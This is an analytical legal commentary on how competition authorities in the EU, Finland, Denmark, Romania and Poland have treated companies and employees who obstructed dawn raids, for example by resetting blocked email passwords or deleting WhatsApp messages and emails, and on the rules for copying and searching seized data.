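The General Court extended the E.ON rule on broken seals to email. The Commission had to prove that someone had access to Mr M.'s blocked account, which the log file showed, but not that anyone had changed or deleted an email. The inspectors also did not have to search the rest of the system for copies, because they were entitled to find the emails where the company normally kept them.

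The court applied the same reasoning to the diversion. The companies said it was brief and affected only a few unimportant emails, since the investigation concerned events going back to 2006. The court held that the number and importance of the emails did not affect whether there was a breach. It was enough that the inspection decision covered them, which the companies did not deny.

It also doubted that everything had been available on the server. According to an annex to the inspection report, the inspectors had tried to restore some files, but the result was "strange" and many documents were still missing. The court did not explain in its judgment what went wrong, and mentioned the episode only for completeness.

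The E.ON rule suits email less well than it suits the unlisted papers in Munich, because a backup or server copy may let inspectors check later for missing emails. But the inspectors would have had to rely on systems run by the same department that had just undone their block, and a backup made before an email arrived cannot show that someone later deleted it. The court's rule therefore seems right for deciding whether the company obstructed the inspection. The case for considering a complete, independently held backup is stronger when setting the fine.

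### Whose job it was to tell the IT staff

EPH and EPIA also argued that the inspectors gave poor instructions and should have told the people concerned what they had to do and what penalties the companies faced. The General Court held that the duty to cooperate begins when the company receives the inspection decision, not when a particular employee hears about it. Inspectors have only a few days, so they can give their instructions to the authorised people and expect the company to carry them out. They did not have to warn each employee about fines.

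As part of this argument, the companies pointed out that a blocked account, unlike a sealed room, is not visibly blocked. A technician who has not been told about an inspection may think the user has simply forgotten the password, and resetting forgotten passwords is part of the job. The companies concluded that the Commission should do more to inform people when it blocks an account than when it seals a room. The court said only that the inspectors' instructions had been clear and that the companies had to carry them out. The point deserved a fuller answer, because the court's reply settles who is responsible but does not make another technician less likely to reset the password.

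Finally, the companies argued that Mr H. did not work for them. The court rejected this because Mr J. had himself introduced Mr H. to the inspectors as the person responsible for IT, and the IT department worked for the two companies under their direction. A company is liable for the acts of anyone generally authorised to act on its behalf, whoever pays that person's salary. The Commission had also opened proceedings against J&T Finance Group, according to Agence Europe's *Proceedings are opened against Czech group J&T to investigate obstruction of Commission* (2010), but it fined only EPH and EPIA. The law firm Noerr's *E-raids* (2014), published the day after the judgment, advised companies to train outsourced IT departments for inspections too.

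In March 2013, a year after the fine, the Commission also made its explanatory note more explicit. The version that Mr J. received in 2009 covered searching and copying electronic documents. *European Commission dawn raids* (Citron, 2013) reported that the revised version said a company might have to provide staff to block email accounts temporarily and must inform the employees affected. According to the National Law Review, this was the first time the note had explicitly required companies to make their IT staff available. EPH and EPIA therefore had a clear spoken instruction and a general duty to cooperate, but not the written explanation that companies get today.

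The current version, from 2024, refers to user accounts in general rather than just email accounts. The European Commission can now also ask a company to keep it informed of the instructions given to employees who carry out the inspectors' requests. Asking about this on the first afternoon in Prague might have revealed that Mr H. had not told his staff.

### How the Commission arrived at €2.5 million

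EPH's turnover in 2010 was €990.7 million, so the 1% cap allowed a fine of up to about €9.9 million. The Commission imposed about a quarter of that. As in the E.ON case, it published no calculation, and the court did not require one.

The Commission did give its reasons. It cited the need to deter, as it had against E.ON, and stressed that electronic records are easier to manipulate than paper. There had been two incidents, and the fact that one was negligent did not make the infringement as a whole less serious. The incidents had also lasted for much of a three-day inspection, and the longer an account is open or emails are diverted, the greater the risk that someone interferes with the records.

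EPH and EPIA asked for a lower fine because they were small, recently established and inexperienced in competition law. The court replied that none of this had prevented them from following clear instructions, and that the cap on fines already reflects a company's size. They also argued that the Commission had not brought a competition case against them after the inspection. The court held that this was irrelevant, since an inspection takes place before anyone can know whether there was an offence.

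The companies received some credit for cooperating, though the Commission did not say how much. Mr H. had signed the minutes, and the companies had acknowledged both incidents in a letter. But Mr H. explained what happened only after the inspectors noticed something was wrong, and the companies then tried to cast doubt on whether there had been any violation. In April 2011, 17 months after the inspection, they were still providing new information about the password reset. The Commission sent them a supplementary statement of objections, its formal list of charges, that July and held a second hearing in October.

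Finally, EPH and EPIA compared their fine with E.ON's. E.ON had paid 15 times as much in euros, but only 0.14% of its turnover against their 0.25%, and they considered a broken seal the more serious breach. The court saw similar harm in both cases, because in each the inspectors could no longer be sure that the evidence was complete. It added that EPH and EPIA had committed two separate acts, one of them deliberate, and that the Commission may raise the level of its fines over time. This is a fair reason for a higher percentage. But the Commission imposed a single sum for both incidents, so nobody can tell what the fine for the phone call alone would have been.

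### What a password cannot freeze

A seal and a changed password both depend on the company leaving them alone. The people at E.ON had no reason to touch the seal, but an IT department resets passwords and changes mail settings every day, and inspectors need its help to block the accounts. Inspectors cannot remove the administrators' ability to make such changes without taking over the whole system, and the same would be true of the people who run a data centre's server clusters.

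The log file partly makes up for this. Unlike a seal, it showed the Commission, to the minute, when the connection to Mr M.'s account began and ended. But nothing in the judgment indicates that it also showed what anyone did with the emails.

The diversion exposed a different problem, which is that a mailbox keeps receiving emails during an inspection, while the papers in a sealed room stay the same unless someone goes in. In *EC welcomes General Court judgment confirming its inspection powers in the area* (2014), the European Commission said that it needs to see emails exchanged during an inspection as well as older ones. The new emails may be especially useful if employees are discussing what the inspectors might find. A new password does not protect them, because an administrator can redirect them before they arrive without logging in to the account.

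Employees can also stop writing to the person whose mailbox is being examined. This happened on 8 November 2018, when the French competition authority inspected the engineering group Akka. Its officials were searching a regional director's laptop at Mérignac, near Bordeaux, while colleagues were still copying him in on an email discussion. At 2:49 p.m. a manager who reported to him replied that the subject was closed and removed him from the recipients. Two minutes later another colleague asked everyone to stop copying the director in.

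The manager admitted that he had wanted to hide the messages from the officials. Akka's internal investigation found that the director had asked to be removed from the discussion, supposedly so that his inbox would not fill up during the search. The officials recovered the discussion from the manager's phone. France's Autorité de la concurrence held in its *Décision n° 19-D-09 du 22 mai 2019 relative à des pratiques d'obstruction* (2019) that this recovery did not undo the obstruction, citing the EPH ruling that the number and importance of the emails are irrelevant. It fined the group €900,000 for the obstruction and for a broken seal at another office, which Akka blamed on an employee looking for sweets.

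Akka argued on appeal that the manager had been free to use his email as he liked, because the officials were not searching his computer and had let him keep it. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, rejected this argument in *Arrêt n° 848 FS-B* (2021). It held that permission to keep working did not include permission to obstruct the inspection, and that the company was responsible for its employees' actions.

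## Messages deleted during inspections: IFF and national cases

In June 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavourings, €15.9 million, its first fine for deleting WhatsApp messages during an inspection. An IT department can block an email account before its owner notices, but a phone stays with its user until an inspector asks for it, and deleting a conversation takes only a minute.

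Competition authorities in Finland, Denmark, Romania and Poland have dealt with similar conduct under their national laws. All four held the company responsible for what one person did. They differ on how much a company benefits if that person disobeyed instructions or if the company admitted what had happened. Only the Polish authority also fined the person.

### The work phone at IFF

The inspection of IFF's French subsidiary in March 2023 was part of an investigation into suspected collusion between makers of consumer fragrances. The inspectors wanted to see the records of, among others, a senior employee of both the subsidiary and its American parent. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), he deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor after learning that he was a target of the inspection. The messages were on his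 work phone and contained business information.

IFF handed over the phone without mentioning the deletion. The inspection team included forensic IT experts with software that detects deleted or altered data. According to the European Commission, they found evidence that data had disappeared from the phone after IFF received the inspection decision. The timing mattered because the duty to preserve evidence begins with that decision.

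After the inspectors raised the matter, IFF immediately admitted the deletion and helped them restore the messages from a backup system the same day. The Commission believes the inspectors recovered "most or possibly all" of the relevant data, but it is hard to be more certain without a complete copy for comparison. The other person in a WhatsApp conversation also has a copy on their phone, but a competitor who may also be under suspicion has the same reason to delete it.

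The Commission found that IFF had intentionally produced incomplete records. In its view, IFF committed the breach when it handed over a phone with messages missing, and restoring them later could not undo it. The General Court had reasoned similarly about the server copies of EPH's emails.

### How the Commission reached €15.9 million

E.ON and EPH never learned how the Commission had got from its reasons to a sum. IFF's fine came with a short calculation.

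The Commission first chose a percentage of turnover to reflect how serious the breach was. It considered tampering with records during an inspection very serious by nature. A senior employee had also deleted the messages intentionally, and they were relevant to the investigation. The European Commission's press release, *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages* (2024), adds that nobody had told the inspectors. The Commission also considered the need for deterrence and settled on 0.30%, which was about €31.8 million of IFF's 2023 worldwide turnover of €10.615 billion. It added nothing for duration because deletion is instantaneous.

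The Commission then halved the fine to 0.15% of IFF's turnover, or €15.9 million after rounding, because IFF had cooperated. The maximum fine, 1% of turnover, would have been about €106 million.

The calculation is clear, but the 0.30% is not much easier to predict than E.ON's €38 million was. The Commission listed the factors without giving any of them a weight, so a company could not work out from the list why the figure was 0.30% rather than 0.20% or 0.50%. The 0.30% was higher than the percentage in any of the Commission's three earlier cases of this kind, but after the discount IFF paid almost the same share of its turnover as E.ON, which had paid 0.14% for a negligent breach that it denied throughout.

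In a European Commission report, the Hearing Officer, who checks that the Commission has respected a company's procedural rights, listed three grounds for the 50% reduction: IFF admitted the deletion when the inspectors detected it, helped to restore the data, and then took part in a "cooperation procedure". The Commission did not divide the 50% among the three grounds.

The cooperation procedure comes from cartel cases, where companies can settle in return for a lower fine. The Commission had never used it for obstruction before this case. At the end of April 2024, IFF submitted a document in which it accepted liability and named the highest fine it would accept. It also gave up an oral hearing and further access to the Commission's file, provided the formal charges matched what it had admitted. The Commission sent those charges on 16 May and adopted its decision on 24 June, 15 months after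 the deletion. EPH, which contested its case through two hearings, had waited 28 months for its decision.

The Commission saves time this way, and the company gets a smaller and more predictable fine. But a company that has accepted liability and a maximum fine has little left to challenge in court, so the 0.30% is a figure the Commission chose and IFF agreed to.

### Twenty-five minutes in Helsinki

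On 12 January 2023, two months before the inspection at IFF, the Finnish competition authority (Kilpailu- ja kuluttajavirasto) inspected the care company Attendo Suomi, other care providers and their trade association. It suspected that competitors were cooperating illegally in the market for assisted living for older people. The authority later described the events in its request for a fine, *Esitys markkinaoikeudelle seuraamusmaksun määräämiseksi* (2024).

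At about 9:40 a.m. the inspectors delivered their decision at Attendo's Helsinki office and reminded the company not to remove or destroy anything. One of the managers whose messages they wanted to examine, whom the authority calls director A, was not there. The inspectors asked Attendo to summon him, and a colleague tried to phone him in their presence. Between 9:59 and 10:24 director A deleted five WhatsApp conversations. Four were with managers of competing businesses, and the fifth was with another Attendo director.

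When he arrived, the inspectors took his phone and made a temporary copy of its contents. They started processing the copy a week later at their own offices. On 20 January the forensic software showed that he had deleted conversations after the inspection began.

The software had not marked the fifth conversation as deleted, so the authority had to infer the deletion. In the copy, the conversation's only entry was WhatsApp's automatic encryption notice, and its last activity was at 9:59 on the morning of the inspection. When director A later restored his messages from a backup, the conversation contained 172 entries.

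The authority concluded that he had also cleared his call log. The earliest call in the log was one he received at 10:50, although Attendo had started trying to reach him more than an hour earlier. Attendo questioned the evidence but gave no other plausible explanation for the gap. The authority cited the E.ON judgment on this point.

On 23 January director A came to the authority's offices and admitted deleting conversations when he knew about the inspection. The authority used an iCloud backup to recover 308 messages from the five conversations, the oldest from 2019. But the phone had made that backup at 8:57 p.m. the day before the inspection, so anything he sent or received later was missing. Some of the people he had been writing to were also under inspection, and the backup would not have contained any messages he exchanged with them about it that morning.

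The Finnish authority cannot impose such a fine itself, so in May 2024 it asked the Market Court, which hears competition cases, to impose €4,373,760. The authority had started from 0.6% of the Finnish company's 2023 turnover of €911.2 million, or about €5.5 million, and taken off 20% because Attendo had helped to restore the conversations. The court imposed €1.5 million on 31 March 2025. According to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Market Court imposed a €1.5 million penalty payment on Attendo* (2025), this was the first fine for a procedural violation in Finland.

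### An employee who had orders not to delete

Attendo had described director A as a single part-time employee. The authority answered that he held a responsible position, and that a company would be liable for an ordinary employee's conduct too. It relied on the EU rule, also seen in the EPH case, that a company is liable for the conduct of anyone generally entitled to act on its behalf, even if its management neither permitted the conduct nor knew about it.

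The authority applied the same reasoning to intent, asking whether director A had acted intentionally and attributing his state of mind to Attendo. A company can therefore be legally responsible for intentionally obstructing an inspection even if everyone else there tried to help the inspectors.

Attendo seems to have been in roughly this position. Kauranen reports in *Markkinaoikeuden päätös korostaa kilpailuoikeudellisten compliance-ohjelmien merkitystä*, a commentary published by the law firm DLA Piper, that the company had trained its staff for inspections and stressed that they must not destroy data. Director A told the court that Attendo's general counsel had called him soon after the inspection began and forbidden him to delete anything from his phone.

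Attendo was still liable, and the Market Court considered the obstruction serious. But the court gave much more weight than the authority had to Attendo's precautions and its help afterwards. It called his behaviour surprising from the company's point of view and practically impossible to prevent, and noted that his role in the company had shrunk. It imposed a fine of about 0.16% of turnover, close to IFF's percentage, although the authority had started from twice the percentage the Commission used.

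The authority had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same man. It gave Attendo no credit for the training and held his experience of an earlier inspection against the company, because he knew from it that inspectors would search messaging apps. Both views make sense, since his experience made him more blameworthy, while the training and the phone call made everyone else at Attendo less so. If the law treats his intent as the company's, a court can take this difference into account only in the size of the fine.

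There is a good reason not to let the difference decide liability as well. Any company could tell its staff not to delete messages and still benefit if an employee deleted evidence anyway. Inspectors would find it hard to tell a sincere instruction from one issued only to protect the company. In this case, the evidence of the phone call came partly from the man who had deleted the messages, and he had also cleared the log that would have shown when he received the call. The general counsel's phone or the telephone company may have had a record of it, so the court was not necessarily wrong to believe him. But a reduction of nearly two-thirds from the sum requested gives companies a strong incentive to produce this kind of evidence.

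The phone was away from the inspected premises when he deleted the messages, and the authority had no court permission to inspect anything other than business premises. According to Kauranen, the court held that the authority did not need such permission, because the inspection was directed at Attendo's premises and the law gives inspectors access to all material available to the company, on any device.

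The judgment was not final. The law firm Krogerus (2025) reported in September 2025 that the case was pending before the Supreme Administrative Court.

### Five thousand deletions in Esbjerg

The Danish competition authority (Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen) suspected that the franchise system of JobTeam, a Danish temp agency, restricted competition. Officials arrived at JobTeam's office in Esbjerg with a court order at 9 a.m. on 23 April 2024. The authority describes that morning in its decision of 25 June 2026, *Afgørelse om Jobteam A/S’ obstruktion af kontrolundersøgelse*.

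At 9:05 the officials told a JobTeam representative that deleting data could lead to a fine, and they named the employees whose data they wanted to copy. The representative went to tell colleagues about the inspection and came back at about 9:25. Four minutes later one of the named employees started deleting emails and continued until 10:01. At 10:30 JobTeam's lawyer told the officials that an employee had deleted emails "in panic", and that the company thought they were recoverable and would help restore them. The officials asked JobTeam to do nothing further and said they would collect the log files.

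JobTeam now denies that the officials warned it about deletion or made clear whose data they wanted. Three weeks after the inspection began, the authority sent the company a report recording that the officials had done both, and gave it two weeks to comment. JobTeam did not object until March 2026, when it replied to the draft decision. The authority adds that the dispute makes no difference, because a company that has received a court order for an inspection should know that its staff must not delete anything.

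The log came from Microsoft 365, the online office software that JobTeam used for email. It records 44 details about each deletion, including the time, the user, the name of the item and the folder it was in before and after. To read it, one has to know how deletion works in Outlook, the email program:

- An ordinary deletion moves an email to the Deleted Items folder, where it stays until someone removes it.
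- Deleting it from that folder makes it disappear from the user's view, after a warning that the deletion is permanent. By default the system still keeps the email for 14 days, and the user can get it back through a recovery function.
- Removing it from the recovery function as well is the last step, after which the user can no longer restore it.

The employee mostly took the first two steps, so the log lists many of the same emails twice. News reports gave a figure of 5,000. The log contains 5,142 events for those 32 minutes, but the authority's breakdown by minute points to only about 3,200 separate items. Some 1,340 of them had probably been in the Deleted Items folder already, so the employee removed roughly 1,900 from other folders.

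The order of the deletions is more revealing than their number. In the first three minutes, the employee deleted 521 items, many of them correspondence with a person who had contacted the authority that year about JobTeam's conduct. The employee then emptied the Deleted Items folder, which contained emails going back to 2015. At 9:36, the employee deleted 36 emails to a second person who had contacted the authority. This took less than four seconds, presumably after searching for the name and selecting everything. Two minutes later, the employee deleted 643 emails to a former franchisee.

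The log in the Danish case named each deleted item, whereas the one at EPH had shown only that someone was connected to an account. The Danish authority therefore had, in effect, a list of what the employee thought was most dangerous. It restored the emails and chose several as evidence for its investigation of the franchise system.

### If the emails come back

JobTeam's lawyer, Jacob Borum, argues that the deletion was not obstruction, because the authority restored some of the material (Hansen, 2026, *Medarbejder slettede ‘i panik’ 5.000 e-mail under kontrolbesøg*, in the Danish newspaper B.T.). The company had made the argument in more detail to the authority. Danish law penalises a company that "resists" an inspection and does not mention deletion. The notes to the legislation give the example of a company that withholds information and so delays or limits an inspection. In JobTeam's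 view, a deletion therefore counts only if it caused a delay or a limitation.

The authority accepts part of this. It says that carelessly deleting spam outside the subject of an inspection would not necessarily be obstruction. Here, however, the employee had deleted relevant correspondence on a large scale, and the authority found that the purpose was to keep it from the officials. It also found that some harm remained, because it had recovered the files but not all of their folders. It compared the result to shredded papers taped back together, which are harder to read and no longer in their original context.

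The comparison favours the authority a little, since a restored email is legible. But losing the folders matters, because filing an email under a particular customer or franchisee can show what the company thought it was about. 19 subfolders of the inbox were missing from the version of the copied data that the authority used to review the deletions. The missing folders are also the better answer to JobTeam, because they meet the company's own test. The authority could have relied entirely on the EU cases, in which nobody has to prove that evidence was lost, but Denmark had no earlier case and its law is worded differently.

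As a fallback, JobTeam argued that the employee had at most attempted to obstruct the inspection, and that Danish criminal law does not punish an attempt that cannot succeed or that the person voluntarily abandons. The authority replied that the offence was complete once the employee had deleted the emails. It added that any abandonment was not voluntary, because fear of discovery and penalties had prompted the disclosure.

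The other authorities have not accepted recovery as a defence either. The Finnish authority would not even treat recovery as making the breach less serious, because director A's actions would have kept the evidence out of the inspection if nobody had noticed. Bird & Bird's *Deleting work-related WhatsApp messages during inspection* notes that the Market Court assessed the deletion regardless of whether the data was relevant to the investigation.

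I expect JobTeam to lose on this point if it appeals, at least if the Danish courts follow the EU cases. Whether deleted data can be recovered depends on backup times and default settings that the person deleting it may not know about. The employee in Esbjerg ignored a warning that deletion was permanent, and the emails survived because the system kept deleted items for 14 days. If that were enough for an acquittal, two cases in which employees did the same thing for the same reason could end differently because their IT departments had chosen different settings.

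The authority has found a violation but has not set a fine. JobTeam had eight weeks to challenge the decision before the Competition Appeals Board or the courts. According to MLex's *JobTeam should be fined for resisting antitrust inspection, Danish watchdog says* (2026), the fine will be set after any appeals.

### What cooperation is worth

Recovery does help a company when an authority sets the fine, provided that the company assisted. How much it helps varies a good deal:

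| | IFF | Attendo |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered the deletion | Inspectors, during the inspection | The authority, eight days after the inspection began |
| Turnover used | €10.615 billion | €911.2 million |
| Starting percentage | 0.30% | 0.6% |
| Reduction proposed or granted by the authority | 50% | 20% |
| Resulting sum | €15.9 million | €4.4 million |
| Final or latest fine | €15.9 million | €1.5 million, under appeal in September 2025 |

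The Finnish authority reduced Attendo's fine by only 20% because the company began to help after the authority had found the deletion, more than a week into the inspection. The authority thought Attendo could also have asked director A about his call log and reported his answer, instead of leaving the authority to work it out alone. IFF also admitted nothing until the inspectors had found the deletion. Its discount was more than twice as large, but part of it was for accepting liability and a maximum fine, which Attendo had not done.

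JobTeam's lawyer told the officials about the deletion half an hour after it had stopped and before they had found it. Under the Commission's reasoning in IFF, this should earn a larger discount than admitting the deletion after officials had found it. But JobTeam has since contested nearly everything, so it has little claim to the part of the discount that IFF got for settling.

The Danish authority has said that JobTeam's offer to help restore the emails may count as a mitigating circumstance. The early disclosure should also carry significant weight, because other companies' lawyers will have less reason to disclose deletions early if doing so brings no benefit. JobTeam was probably afraid of being found out, since the authority exports the log to check for deletions anyway, but the same is true of most confessions.

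### An uninstalled app in Romania

In the newest and quickest of these cases, the Romanian competition authority inspected Philips România and ten of its distributors or resellers from 28 to 30 July 2026. MLex's *Philips fined in Romania for obstructing antitrust dawn raid* (2026) says the authority suspected them of sharing out tenders for medical ultrasound equipment and patient monitors. On 9 September, six weeks after the inspections, the authority announced that it had fined Philips România about 5.18 million lei (roughly €1 million) for providing incomplete documents.

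An employee who had heard about the inspection uninstalled WhatsApp from a mobile device they used for work. According to the authority's statement, quoted in *Un angajat Philips România a dezinstalat WhatsApp de pe un dispozitiv* (Zamfir, 2026), this restricted the inspectors' access to "potentially relevant" information in the app.

The word "potentially" makes this finding broader than the one against IFF, where the Commission knew that the messages were with a competitor and concerned business. Uninstalling an app normally removes everything it has stored on the device, so it does not show which conversation, if any, the user was worried about. An employee might do it to hide a cartel or a private matter such as an affair. If the authority does not have to prove loss, this uncertainty does not affect whether there was a breach, but it could reasonably affect the fine.

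Romanian law, unlike EU law, sets a minimum fine for obstructing an inspection as well as a maximum. Zamfir gives the range as 0.5% to 1% of total turnover in the previous year, which implies that Philips România had a turnover of between about 520 million and 1.04 billion lei. Even the Romanian minimum is a larger share of turnover than the 0.30% the Commission started from in IFF, before any discount. But the Romanian figures are for the local company, while the Commission used the turnover of IFF's whole group. In euros, IFF paid about 16 times as much as Philips România.

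### Half a password in Kraków

In all of these cases an employee interfered, and the company paid or will have to pay. Poland's competition authority, UOKiK, fined a company and then its chief executive.

The company was Platinium Wellness, which runs fitness clubs. UOKiK officials came to its Kraków office with police on 24 January 2017 and asked for the chief executive's emails. He used a Gmail account for work but could not remember the password, which he said was saved on a laptop at home. A minority shareholder fetched the laptop, which arrived at about 2:10 p.m. The chief executive then pointed out that the account also contained private emails. The officials told him that they would copy the mailbox first and decide the next day how to select the relevant emails.

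The officials then tried to solve the problem that the Commission's inspectors had failed to solve in Prague. They blocked the account with a new password, half of which was typed by the chief executive and half by an official at 2:45 p.m. Neither knew the other's half, so the company could not tamper with the emails or accuse the officials of tampering. The officials started copying all emails since the beginning of 2012 to their own computer. The copying was slow, so they left at about 4:50 p.m. and let it run overnight.

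But to set the shared password, the officials had first reset the old one through the chief executive's mobile phone, which Gmail accepted as proof of his identity. After they left, the chief executive used the phone to reset the password again, and the copying stopped. At about 9:55 the next morning, he told the officials what he had done. When they asked for the new password, he left the room, returned a few minutes later and refused to give it to them or type it in himself.

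The split password blocked ordinary logins, but the chief executive could still use his phone to recover the account without knowing the password. The officials could have prevented this by removing his phone number from the account's settings, or by keeping the phone until they had finished copying, if Polish law allowed it. Similarly, a technician at EPH could undo the block there without knowing the password.

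UOKiK's *Decyzja nr DOK-1/2021* (2021) fined the company 500,000 złoty (€108,347). Less than four months later, UOKiK's *Decyzja nr DOK-3/2021* (2021) fined the chief executive personally 150,000 złoty, about €32,500 at the same exchange rate. Both fines, imposed four years after the search, were for changing the password, which interrupted the copying, and for refusing to provide the new one.

A personal fine has a clearer purpose where the interests of the company and the individual diverge, as they apparently did at Attendo in Helsinki. The general counsel told director A not to delete anything, but he did it anyway, and Attendo received the fine. The chief executive of Platinium Wellness is not an obvious parallel. He ran the company and had signed for the documents that set out the penalties, so nobody could say that the company had tried to stop him. Fining both him and the company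 may simply have increased the total fine for one man's decision.

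## Copying computer data for later review: Nexans and Prysmian

The officials in Kraków were still copying the chief executive's mailbox when he reset the password and they lost access to it. The reset did not affect anything they had already copied. Inspectors therefore try to copy computer data early and search it afterwards on their own machines.

Copying a hard drive has the drawback of capturing everything its user kept on it, most of which has nothing to do with a cartel. In early 2009 the Commission copied hard drives at two makers of power cables, Nexans in France and Prysmian in Italy, and took the copies to Brussels to search. Both companies argued that Regulation 1/2003 did not allow this, but the Court of Justice ruled against them in 2020 (cases C-606/18 P and C-601/18 P). Companies have had more success challenging the Commission's reasons for an inspection than challenging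 the copying.

### From a laptop to the case file

Inspectors first choose the people whose data they want. The European Commission's *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018), a paper for an OECD meeting, calls these people custodians. For each custodian, inspectors choose the devices and servers to search, the period, and the file types. They revise these choices throughout the visit, based on what they find there and what colleagues find at other companies inspected at the same time.

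Collecting the data can be slow. Inspectors copy shared files over the company's own network, so they depend on its speed and expect the company to give their downloads priority. Old backup tapes can take even longer, because the company may no longer own a machine that reads them.

Inspectors can make a forensic copy of a laptop or a loose drive. Forensic software can read the whole storage device, including the parts that the computer lists as empty, whereas ordinary copying duplicates only the files listed in a folder. Deleting a file often removes only its listing, and the content stays until something else overwrites it, so the forensic copy may contain deleted files. Many newer drives clear the freed space automatically, which makes recovery less likely. The European Commission treats examining this copy as equivalent to examining the original.

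The inspectors then load everything onto a central review platform, which they have used since 2013. The platform indexes the data by going through every document once and recording where each word occurs. An inspector can then search the entire collection for a competitor's name and get the results immediately.

A document that contains a keyword becomes evidence only after an inspector opens it and judges it relevant to the case. The company's lawyers may sit beside the inspectors and watch, but the Commission does not discuss its search terms with them or give them a list. It describes the terms as preliminary steps. Some national authorities discuss keywords with the company, but then keep every document that contains one. The Commission's method gives a company less influence over the search, but fewer irrelevant documents end up in the file.

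Once the company has checked the selection and signed the list, the inspectors wipe their own equipment, but not equipment the company lent them. Back in Brussels, officials may separate an email from its attachments and give each a reference number.

### What a hash value proves

Once the data has left the building, both sides need a way to show that nobody has changed it. They can use a hash value, a code computed from the data, like the one on the Commission's demonstration stick. SHA-256, a widely used method of computing hash values, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Even a tiny change to the data gives a code that looks unrelated. For example, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

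Suppose an inspector computes the SHA-256 hash of a data set at the end of an inspection and gives the hash to the company. If the company claims three years later that an official altered an email, anyone can recompute the hash from the Commission's copy. If the two hashes match, the data is almost certainly identical, because there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes (about 10<sup>77</sup>) and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash.

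This works only if the person under suspicion could not also replace the recorded hash, so it helps if the company has its own copy of the data and the hash. A hash also cannot show what happened to the data before someone computed it. At IFF, a hash of the copied phone could have shown that the copy stayed the same afterwards, but it would have matched even with the WhatsApp messages missing.

### The hard drives of 2009

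The Commission's inspectors arrived at Nexans and Prysmian on 28 January 2009. On the third day at Nexans, Citron recounts, they discovered that someone had deleted the contents of an employee's hard drive after the inspection began. They recovered some of the files. At the end of the visit they copied the whole drive and some other documents, put two copies in a sealed envelope and gave a third to Nexans' lawyers. One of those lawyers, Mark Powell, complained that the Commission had removed a copy of an entire hard drive and four DVD-ROMs, according to The Global Legal Post. At Prysmian the inspectors copied three people's hard drives and also took the copies to Brussels under seal.

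A month later, officials opened the envelopes at the Commission's offices in front of the companies' lawyers. They searched the contents and printed what they considered relevant. For Nexans this took eight working days, according to the law firm Stibbe, while the inspection itself had lasted four days.

The Commission calls this a continued inspection and now follows a more detailed procedure for it. It agrees a date with the company, invites it to watch the opening of the envelope and the whole review, and names every participating official in a written mandate. The officials seal the review room overnight and wipe the equipment at the end. The Commission can also return the envelope unopened, or leave it with the company and come back on an announced visit to search the data. Noerr, commenting on an earlier version of the explanatory note, advised companies to offer to keep the envelope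 themselves and to ask for a copy of its contents.

### Examine first, copy second?

Nexans' main argument relied on the order of the powers listed in Article 20(2), where examining records comes before taking copies. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Nexans argued that inspectors therefore could not copy a hard drive and a set of emails without first examining them in some meaningful way. It also argued that they had to examine them at the company. *CJEU Case C-606/18 P / Judgment* (2020), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reports that Nexans also relied on the wording of the inspection decision, its rights of defence and the right to respect for private life, home and communications.

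The argument had some support in the Regulation. The power to seal rooms suggests that the Council expected inspectors to return the next morning if they ran out of time. The Commission's own explanation in the E.ON case, that its officials had to search on site, points the same way. But the obstacle there was practical, and a copied hard drive is easier to take away than a filing cabinet.

The General Court rejected both companies' arguments in July 2018. It held that copying the data was a step in using the search software, and so part of the examination. Copying a hard drive so that inspectors can read it differs from copying an email into the case file after they have read it and found it relevant. The court also found nothing in the Regulation that confined the examination to the company's premises if the inspectors could not finish there in the time planned. Nor did it accept that the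 inspection decision, which gave a start date but no end date, ruled out continuing in Brussels.

The Court of Justice dismissed Nexans' appeal on 16 July 2020. It dismissed Prysmian's, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-601/18 / Judgment* (2020) lists as raising the same point about copying without prior examination, on 24 September. Taken together, the judgments of the two courts allow the Commission to continue an inspection in Brussels under these conditions:

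- The inspection has to begin at the company's premises.
- The Commission must have a legitimate reason for moving it, either to make the inspection effective or to avoid disrupting the company's business too much.
- The company must have the same guarantees in Brussels as it had on site, so its lawyers can be present and officials may add only relevant documents to the file.
- The Commission must finish within a reasonable time. Neither company had argued that a gap of one month was too long.
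- If the move causes the company extra costs, the Commission must reimburse them on a reasoned request.

Inspectors can easily meet the condition about a legitimate reason when a company has a lot of data, as nearly every company does. Stibbe expected the judgment to lead to longer and more exhaustive inspections. When inspectors had to finish on site, they could read only as much as their days there allowed, whereas now they are limited by what a court will later consider reasonable.

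Nexans and Prysmian objected to the copying as soon as they could, but in 2012 the General Court refused to rule on it separately. They could raise the matter when they challenged the final decision in the cartel case, or sue for compensation. They could also have refused to let the copies go and then challenged the resulting fine for obstruction, but few companies would dare to do that. The Commission had already told them that it might treat their disagreement as obstruction. Nexans therefore got its final answer on the copying more than eleven years after the inspection. According to Hannes Snellman, the Commission had by then fined 11 cable producers €302 million in total, including €70.6 million for Nexans.

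### What the inspectors may look for

A copied hard drive may contain evidence of offences that nobody suspected. The Commission can open a new investigation if its inspectors find such evidence by chance, but they are not allowed to search for it. The leading case concerns the German railway company Deutsche Bahn.

The Commission ordered the first inspection of Deutsche Bahn on 14 March 2011, according to the judgment text on Lexploria, a legal database. It suspected the group of giving its own subsidiaries better prices for train electricity. The inspectors also found documents about a different matter, how its subsidiary DUSS gave rivals access to its freight terminals. The Commission ordered a second inspection about DUSS while the first was under way, and later a third.

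Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its officials that there was also a complaint about DUSS, so they did not find the documents by chance. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that this briefing had no connection with the stated subject of the inspection and infringed Deutsche Bahn's rights of defence. It annulled the second and third inspection decisions but left the first in place.

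The rule is harder to apply to a keyword search. An inspector leafing through a filing cabinet can easily come across the wrong document by accident, but one who types "DUSS" into a search box is looking for DUSS. The search terms would therefore be the best evidence of whether inspectors had stayed within their subject, but the Commission does not hand them over. In Deutsche Bahn's case, the briefing was undisputed, but another company might have no evidence if its lawyers did not see the screen when the inspectors typed the terms.

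### How much suspicion is enough

The cable companies had already partly succeeded in 2012 in challenging the grounds for their inspections. The Commission's decisions covered all electric cables and associated material. The General Court found that the evidence the Commission held beforehand, including a leniency application, justified an inspection only for high-voltage underwater and underground cables. It annulled the decisions as far as they covered anything else.

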